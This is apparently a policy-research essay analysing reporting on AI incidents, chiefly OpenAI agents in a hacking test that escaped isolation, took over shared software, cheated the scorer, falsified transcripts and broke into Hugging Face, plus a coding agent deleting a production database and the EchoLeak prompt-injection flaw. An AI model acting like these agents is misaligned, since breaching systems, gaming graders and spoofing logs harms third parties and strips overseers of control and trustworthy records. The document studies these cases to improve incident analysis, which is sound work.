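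OpenAI knew more on 21 July but used the same label, calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Four of the five actions it announced were stricter infrastructure controls, a forensic investigation, a patch for the flawed software, and access to OpenAI's models for Hugging Face to use in defence. The fifth was better protection for future training and testing. OpenAI mentioned only there that it also needed to improve its models' alignment, meaning how far they pursue what their developers intend.

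People outside the company soon asked different questions. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, asking whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking and how it had rationalised its behaviour. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wanted to know more about how AI companies use their own AI internally. A list of patched flaws would not explain the model's reasoning or the companies' internal use of AI. The Decoder reports that METR called on companies to log such incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious.

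By 26 August OpenAI had adopted the wider reading. Its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, adds that staff had been slow to escalate early warnings.

| Reading | What went wrong | Remedies in OpenAI's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Agents could reach outside systems through shared software | Stronger isolation, less network access, constant testing by simulated attackers |
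| Alignment | Agents cheated, would not give up, and took on goals from other agents | Reward agents for stopping safely; train them to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Organisational | Staff saw early signs, but the tests went on | Clear rules for escalation, named teams, authority to stop a run |

The remedies in any one row would have left a gap. Isolation does not reduce a model's readiness to cheat, and training a model to stop safely helps little if staff dismiss the alert when it fails to stop. OpenAI planned remedies from all three rows, so the label it chose in July did not determine its final list. This supports the view that different frameworks produce complementary findings, at least in a company that had five weeks, a lot of evidence and considerable outside pressure.

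### The repair of early July

The security label may have mattered more before the attack. OpenAI gives this sequence of warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
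- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the shared software offline. Responders found the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it.

The security team blocked the route the agents had used, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the software. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had set up a new board.

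The team had repaired the way in, which is what security teams look for. OpenAI doesn't mention any change at that point to the tasks or to what agents should do when stuck. It writes that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or see the significance of the agents' communication. In its plan for future incidents, it adds that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This looks like a case of "what you look for is what you find" that had consequences within a week.

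The category was only part of the problem, because the people who dealt with the outage also lacked information that colleagues already had. An unauthorised message board is a security matter by any definition, and if the May team's observation had reached them, they might well have closed the board for good without thinking about alignment. The advice of 27 June also needs to be judged with caution in hindsight. A test in which thousands of agents practise attacking software probably sets off many alerts, and OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff had rightly ignored, so an outsider cannot tell whether the advice was careless or ordinary.

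OpenAI's own judgement of these warnings varies slightly. In the technical report, it writes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the post from the same day it writes that they "should have". The post's wording turns a statement about what was possible into a criticism of the people who were there. The post also leaves out the alert of 27 June, the only point before the attack when, by OpenAI's account, someone considered stopping a run and advised against it.

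### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI explained the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was mainly a search for information about an automated scorer. Most of the agents did not need an answer key, because within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked for the whole test (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags.

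The agents expected a stricter scorer than the one OpenAI used. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days breaking into another company's systems, which did not improve their score.

Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and solutions or records to about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Their results therefore differ from OpenAI's first account, but less than they appear to, and by August OpenAI also described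 both motives.

The difference in July came from the available evidence rather than how OpenAI framed the event, but it would still have affected the repairs. A company can guard the answers better if agents break into systems to find them, whereas if the agents are trying to satisfy an imaginary examiner, it could tell them how it will grade their work.

Another remedy works for both motives, which is to take out the tasks that cannot be done. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the intended weakness. OpenAI counted differently and found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

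(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

That does not prove that the impossible tasks caused the attack, since agents also worked longer on hard tasks and so had more time to find the board. But Wijk and colleagues reached the same conclusion by reading the agents' reasoning. Many agents wrote that their task was impossible before they started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had asked for this question to be included. The answer seems right, though a company might like it because it puts some of the blame on a test written by other people.

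### What more access changed

Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, and each visit changed the report.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later 285 | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A clearer picture of the agents' reasoning, but not of how sophisticated their cooperation was |
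| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A detailed chronology of the joint projects; proof that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but later found that they contained only about 30% of the agents' attack-related activity. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, but until the third visit the investigators thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. A later agent with a similar name had organised much of the cheating.

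This is close to an experiment on the effect of access. The same three people asked the same seven questions each time. The data was the main change, though they also had more time and faster use of the models that helped them read it. A report written after the first visit would have missed the falsified records, whatever accident model it used.

The agreement with OpenAI also limited which questions the investigation could address, however much data was available. The seven questions covered which models took part, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any cooperation, and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out three questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind: whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose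 in training. It also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies.

OpenAI also set the dates. It chose 26 June because agents first took administrator control of the shared software that day, and 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the week after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The independent investigators did not discuss the alert of 27 June, although it falls within the dates, because it concerns what OpenAI's staff did, which their questions did not cover.

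### Records that the agents had altered

In the Tempe crash, investigators could check the operator's account against records from devices in the car. At OpenAI, some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to falsify these records by making a transcript show one command when another had run. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but instead printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

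OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI. Perhaps OpenAI meant a different set of logs. It may also matter that its grader did not read the transcripts and that its monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI had commented on drafts of the report by Wijk and colleagues before both reports came out, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen drafts of OpenAI's, so only OpenAI could have explained the discrepancy. The two reports agree that the agents were trying to fool automated graders and rarely tried to deceive people.

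The investigators also relied on an AI model to read the evidence, because three people could not get through 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. They used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators worry that their anecdotes may be too favorable to the agents, or may make them look more impressive than they were.

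Hugging Face used a different company's model, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct the intrusion, and OpenAI reviewed its training records with automated monitors. Nobody has measured whether language models tend to read other agents charitably, but if they do, the same bias could have entered all three investigations.

### The terms of access and OpenAI's account of itself

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, criticised the terms of the investigators' access to OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed details of how it had trained the research model. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. The private version of the report had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

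Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, because nobody else can see what OpenAI removed. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They make the unusual admission that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

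The published report contains things a company might have preferred to keep quiet, including the falsified records and the long list of limitations. OpenAI took on some risk by inviting outsiders into an unfinished investigation. It shared more than a thousand transcripts, let the investigators question its researchers, and asked them back when they said they had too little data. Their only compensation was free use of its models. Wijk and colleagues call the arrangement an excellent precedent. It was better than no outside investigation, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill at every stage, whereas the NTSB can demand a company's records and needs no invitation to return.

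Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to OpenAI's lack of self-examination. The technical report partly supports this criticism. OpenAI analyses its models' behaviour in detail, with graphs of how often they probed their surroundings over the course of training, but discusses its own staff much more briefly. It reports the advice of 27 June without giving reasons, and does not explain why the May observation failed to reach the people who needed it. In the Tempe case, the NTSB looked beyond the operator's phone use and asked how managers had supervised operators and why they had removed the second operator.

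OpenAI says that its technical report concerns technical lessons and that a separate review of its processes is still under way. It accepts a share of the blame. It calls the incident a "warning shot", writes that it should never have happened, and names weak escalation as a contributing cause. It had also paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at considerable cost. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have been useful on 27 June if the alert had counted as serious enough, but it is hard to say whether the alert would have qualified without knowing why the staff let the run continue.

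OpenAI is more confident about its monitoring. It writes that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system benefited from that work, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would do on the next one. Staff would also still have to respond to the alert, and they had already received one in June.

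Another of OpenAI's tests compared how often a model tried to compromise outside systems under different conditions. With the instructions and software that customers get, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research setting. This is reassuring for customers, but less reassuring about internal tests, where OpenAI leaves out safeguards to find out what a model can do.

It is harder to tell whether a company's interests shaped its account than whether its access to evidence did, because companies seldom say why they left something out. OpenAI's notice of 21 July may be an example. OpenAI wrote, correctly, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It left out that the alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days after Hugging Face had told the public. OpenAI knew those dates when it wrote the notice,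 so lack of evidence does not explain the omission. The notice also describes the test environment as "highly isolated". A team at the company had seen agents reach the internet in May, but whoever wrote the notice may not have known that.

### Where the accounts confirm each other

All the accounts agree that AI agents carried out the attack without human direction, through a very large number of small actions, and that it ended on 13 July. OpenAI's accounts and the independent one also agree that the agents were trying to pass a test and that many knew they were exceeding their task. Some refused to join in. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, even though both were using a system that agents had broken into.

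Much of this agreement is not fully independent, as was true of the agreement among the three investigations of the Swedish hospital death. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies, and OpenAI used their findings in its own report. An error in OpenAI's logs could have passed into every account.

The evidence for the attacker's identity is better. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this a favourite detail. The two companies had found the same credentials through separate investigations, before either had seen the other's evidence.

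No such check exists for what happened inside OpenAI between late May and 7 July. Hugging Face could not see it, and the agreement kept Wijk and colleagues from assessing it. The four accounts therefore give only OpenAI's version of its decisions to let the tests continue and then to restart them.

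## What incident reporting laws and forms ask for

OpenAI decided for itself what to publish about the break-in at Hugging Face and what to show outside investigators. A reporting law can require a company to disclose some of this information, but only about events that meet the law's definition of an incident. The company can stay silent about anything else, and the authority that receives the reports will not know which events are missing from its totals.

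### Four definitions

The OECD's definition is the widest of the four and creates no duty to report. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes it, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it may be a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights.

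The European Union's AI Act has a similar list but sets a higher bar. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "serious incident" must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
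- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name, to report incidents. The requirement covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement" of the law.

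Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It therefore has to judge the cause before any authority sees the case. The supplier of the invented hospital's chatbot might decide that the nurse's failure to check the dose, and not the chatbot, caused the overdose. The words "directly or indirectly" should rule that out, but the supplier applies them. Its accident model can therefore affect whether a record exists and what it contains.

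The Act also leaves some harms to other laws. Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars, so a fatal crash like the one in Tempe would not have to be reported under it. Providers of AI in medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the hospital's chatbot legally counted as a medical device, the child's overdose would still be a serious incident, but the chatbot's provider would not have to report it under Article 73. Someone who counted Article 73 reports might conclude that AI rarely injures patients or pedestrians.

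California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone without authorisation obtains or alters a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and death or injury results;
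- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

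An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Its reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. Developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

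### Duties in force in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15, 10 or 2 days | Applies since August 2026, but the rules on which systems are high-risk do not yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days or 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
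| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours or 24 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OECD definition | Nobody | None | Not a law |

In July 2026 the EU postponed the chapter of the AI Act that determines which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, is in a different chapter, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay does not extend to obligations outside the postponed chapter. On paper, providers must therefore report serious incidents now, but a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

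Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, enforcement of the duties on providers of general-purpose models began on that date.

### Whether anyone had to report the two incidents

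The table applies each definition to the deleted PocketOS database and the Hugging Face break-in, as if all the rules had been in force at the time.

| Rule | PocketOS deletion | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, since coding agents are not on the high-risk list | No, for the same reason |
| Article 55 | Probably not; any report would come from Anthropic | Unclear; OpenAI, without undue delay |
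| SB 53 | No | No, according to the state, though one category is arguable; OpenAI, within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | No | Same question as in California; OpenAI, within 72 hours |
| OECD definition | Fits, without a duty | Fits, without a duty |

For PocketOS, the only doubt is whether Article 55 applies, because the definition of a serious incident does not settle whether business data is property or whether losing it for two days is serious harm. If Anthropic had reported the deletion, it could have explained its model's behaviour, but not why Railway's endpoint lacked a delay or why Crane had left a token in a file. The OECD's monitor has an entry on the deletion only because journalists wrote about it.

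The Hugging Face case is harder to classify under EU law. The Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, which seems to exclude the research model that carried out most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". It is unclear whether agents that broke out of an isolated test were being tested in such conditions. OpenAI would also have had to decide whether the harm was serious. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, which might count as serious harm to property, and stolen personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out that the Commission's draft reporting guidance leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it does not help here.

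The news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". That is clearly right for three of the four categories, since nobody died or was injured and no account describes damage close to $1 billion.

Deception of the developer is more arguable. The statute makes an exception only for deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it states that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Some agents had falsified their records, though mainly to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI denies that this affected the logs its monitors see. A lawyer would also have to show materially increased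 catastrophic risk, which the statute doesn't say how to measure. Snow spoke 16 days before the two August reports on the agents' behaviour, so the state may have reached its view without the most relevant evidence.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. It is unclear from this which bodies OpenAI contacted, when, and what they learned. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation. OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

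The public would have learned little from a mandatory report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information, once a year from January 2027. The report might also have come after OpenAI's own first notice, which it published on 21 July. If the reporting period had started with the internal alert of 19 July, OpenAI would have had until 22 July to report under New York's rule and until 3 August under California's.

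Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Hugging Face could have done so on 16 July, but it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What the forms ask about causes

California's form has four required fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four for New York. None of these fields covers the cause, so when California combines its reports, it will be able to count incidents by legal category and by internal use, but not by what went wrong. New York's new oversight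 office may require additional information after an incident.

Sidhu and colleagues compare three more detailed approaches and add a template of their own. The European Commission's relies on open questions. The OECD's reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, and a proposal by Dixon and Frase of CSET use more fixed categories. The last column of the table contains inferences about what a reporter who answered only the listed questions would probably leave out of a report on the Hugging Face incident.

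| Form | How it asks about causes | Probable omission |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No question | Every cause, unless the company volunteers it |
| European Commission | "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", with root causes left to the final report | The advice of 27 June to let the test run continue, which was not a fault in the system |
| OECD | Direct cause or contributing factor; categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error; failures in data, model or system | The test's unsolvable tasks, which fit none of these well |
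| CSET | Detailed categories, with documents such as model cards | How hundreds of agents cooperated, since a model card describes one model |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Free text on suspected factors, then eight types of factor to tick, plus "unknown" | The order of events, such as the new message board after the rebuild, unless the text includes it |

Other fields can also shape the account. The Commission's form concentrates on harm to users, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not their user. The form also asks for an "end date" without defining it. OpenAI could have given 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, or a date about a week later, because agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems. A researcher comparing how long incidents lasted would get a different duration depending on which date OpenAI chose.

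The OECD asks reporters to choose between direct cause and contributing factor, which brings back the problem of selecting one cause. For PocketOS, a reporter would probably call the agent's command the direct cause, and anyone who counted only direct causes would then miss Railway's role. The template by Sidhu and colleagues avoids this ranking by letting reporters tick every suspected factor, including "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps". Reporters could also use those two boxes to record Uber's staffing decisions, which don't fit in any of the AI Incident Database's four taxonomies.

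### First reports and final reports

With a short deadline, an authority learns of an incident quickly, but the company reports the causes when it knows least about them. OpenAI's 15-day reporting deadline in California would have fallen on 3 August. Three days earlier, Wijk and colleagues had finished their first visit to the company without reaching any confident conclusions. A report based on OpenAI's July account would have given the search for test answers as the agents' main motive.

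How much this matters depends on whether the first report is later updated. The EU lets a provider file an incomplete report followed by a complete one, and requires the provider to investigate. The California and New York laws provide only that a developer "may" amend its report. If few developers do, the states' records will mostly contain first guesses.

The EU also protects some of the evidence. Until it has told the authorities, a provider may not investigate in ways that alter the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule might not have saved the agents' first message board, because OpenAI wiped it while repairing shared software. The repair was not an investigation, and the software was arguably not part of the AI system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* found another gap in 2025: a draft EU code of practice required a "root cause analysis" without describing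 how to do one.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark facts as known, estimated or unknown, and link the first, follow-up and final reports with one number. A reader could then see that a cause was only suspected in the first week. They also tell reporters to describe what the system did without explaining why, and to put suspected causes in a separate field. If the explanation later proves wrong, the description may still be usable.

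### Fixed fields or free text

Fixed fields make reports easy to count and compare. They can also prompt a company to consider unwelcome topics, because an official can see that it left "governance or policy gaps" blank and ask why. The same omission is much harder to notice in an open description.

Free-text answers can record details that the form's designer did not expect. The OECD's framework includes a question about whether several AI systems interacted, and OpenAI could have answered yes. That answer would put the incident in the right category for counting, but only a description could record how the agents had cooperated. However, Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions can produce uninformative answers without enough guidance. A company worried about lawsuits may also write as little as possible. The Commission tries to reassure providers that reporting a serious incident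 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Language models have weakened the case for long lists of categories. An authority can have a model sort reports afterwards, as *Whose Risks Count?* did, so reporters no longer all need to choose from a detailed list, but the reports must still contain the facts. A form with a required description and a few boxes for commonly neglected factors, such as staffing and supervision, would probably lose less information than a form with only one or the other.

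### Near misses and the cost of wider reporting

The EU's definition requires harm, so it excludes near misses. California's category for deceptive models covers some of them, because a developer may have to report a deceptive model before it harms anyone. Dixon and Frase would require companies to report all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. Aviation, health care and industry already collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

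OpenAI had several warnings that a broader rule might have covered. The clearest was the agents' takeover of its shared software, which responders discovered on 5 July. Under a 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack was over. Late near-miss reports can teach other companies something, but they cannot serve as warnings. Even a report on 8 July would have helped only if an official had understood it and acted within days.

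The usual objection to near-miss reporting is that it burdens companies and the officials who read the reports. Suppose 20 developers each report 500 near misses a year, and an official needs two hours to read each report. Reading them all would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time jobs. If each report were a short form with fixed fields that took five minutes to check, the total would be about 830 hours. Officials could then request full accounts of the most unusual 2%, which would take another 400 hours to read. Fixed fields therefore suit near misses better than serious incidents, which generate fewer reports and deserve a careful reading.

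A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If every alert from a monitoring tool led to a report, a developer could file fewer reports by making the tool less sensitive, and its record would appear to improve. Counting only what the tools detect would also miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

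## Proposals for analysing AI incidents better

After a company reports an incident, someone still has to work out why it happened. Sidhu and colleagues describe such analysis as "nascent" in AI. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to improve it, but each relies on its own framework, which may correct one distortion and introduce another.

### Factors and logs for agent incidents

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan wrote *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* because public reports rarely contain the evidence an investigator of AI agents needs. They sort possible causes into three groups:

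- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the "scaffolding", the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access or a web page containing hidden commands.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a sound choice badly. The label does not imply that agents think as people do.

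In the PocketOS case, the token in an unrelated file was a contextual factor. If the agent's account is right, it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system, which would be an error of understanding. Its readiness to delete anything without asking may have come from training, which would make it a system factor.

The paper also identifies which records could reveal each group of factors. A user's prompts can reveal only contextual factors, and a log of changes to the system can reveal only system factors, while the agent's reasoning and actions can reveal factors in all three groups. A company that hands over only the prompts will therefore steer an investigator towards the user's request. Some records may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers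 have nothing stored.

Better records would reduce the guesswork in labels based on news reports. The AI Incident Database attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". The developer's records might show whether the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers caused the bias.

The framework also distorts analysis, because everything in it centres on the agent. Its detailed list of factors has no entry for a company's decision to release a system, or for staff who let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's did on 27 June. It also assumes that system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which then lead to harm. Ezell and his co-authors acknowledge that their list is incomplete and propose letting investigators add to it, but the Swedish manuals suggest that investigators mostly look for what a form covers.

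So far the framework has had one worked example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, the researchers could name a likely factor in each group, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed. Failure to recognise them would call for better detection, while knowing obedience would call for training the model to refuse. The example is a good argument for keeping logs, but it does not test whether two investigators with the same logs would reach the same answer. Logs of a model's written reasoning also have limits, because that reasoning does not always match what produced the model's actions.

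### A registry that marks what does not fit

*The Agent Incident Registry* addresses forced labels, such as the MIT field that required a choice between AI and human as the main cause of the Tempe crash. Its compilers found 602 candidate events, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record needs a source and an exact quotation, and the compilers mark a field "unknown" when the source doesn't give the information. They also matched the records to a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a software security organisation. For 36 records, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems such as self-driving cars, they wrote "out of scope" instead of picking the nearest risk.

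An analyst can see from these admissions which questions can't be answered from the registry. The sources do not show how the safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 cases. The agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in every case, so nobody could use these records to find out whether narrower access tokens prevent accidents.

The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong.

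| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but that share would fall if researchers published more demonstrations. Mixing disclosure routes can also create a false pattern. Among cases where a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. When the compilers gave each level of autonomy the same mixture of disclosure routes, using all 487 records, the figures were 42% and 45%. Some of the groups in that adjustment contain only one or two records, so it cannot rule out an effect of autonomy, but it does show that the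 original gap is weak evidence for one.

Marking poor fits helps only with categories that somebody has thought to include. The OWASP list concerns security, and the registry has no required field for a company's staffing or release decisions. The compilers classed the starting point of 113 events as "other". They also exclude deepfakes and audits of biased output. They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

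A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the compilers rightly give no figure for agreement between the two. A comparison with InjecAgent, a security test for agents, provides better evidence that the registry is useful. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent involve an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records do not. A developer who relied only on InjecAgent would not test for an accident like the PocketOS deletion. This finding holds even though the registry is not a representative sample, because a few real cases are enough to reveal a gap in a test.

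### Fixing the question before counting

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a method called SORT. The analyst first fills in the four terms that give the method its name: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The analyst then estimates the harm and the amount of use separately. Estimating use supplies the denominator that incident databases lack, and setting the question first makes it harder to choose a convenient definition after seeing the totals.

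The researchers also applied SORT to automated cars on US public roads. The federal regulator recorded 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. The researchers estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The 2025 mileage is the least reliable number. It depends on the share of all automated driving done by Waymo, the largest operator. The researchers had two figures for that share, 49% and 68%, and averaged the results. The lower share gives about 234 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million miles, while the higher gives 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. The crash rate falls in both cases, so the conclusion holds.

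SORT also lets an analyst decline to answer. The researchers did so for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms and for wrongful arrests based on facial recognition because they could not estimate the trends well enough, though a simple count of database records would have produced a trend for both.

However, the results now depend much more on how the question is worded. If it covers all crashes with injury or damage, a dented bumper counts the same as Elaine Herzberg's death, and a question about deaths alone might produce a different trend. The researchers acknowledge that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". Before July 2026, few people would have thought to ask how often agents on a message board jointly break into another company, so someone has to read incidents with an open mind before anyone can write good questions about them.

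The tests of SORT are small. On two questions, the researchers compared the incidents a language model chose as matches with those chosen by three or four people. Average agreement (kappa) between the model and a person was 0.69 for car injuries and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between two people. One of the model's scores was 1.0, possibly because the person had seen the model's answers. The researchers call this a sanity check. In their survey of 44 people who work on AI risk, about 80% said they would use the method themselves, which is more evidence of demand than of accuracy.

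### Control diagrams for AI systems

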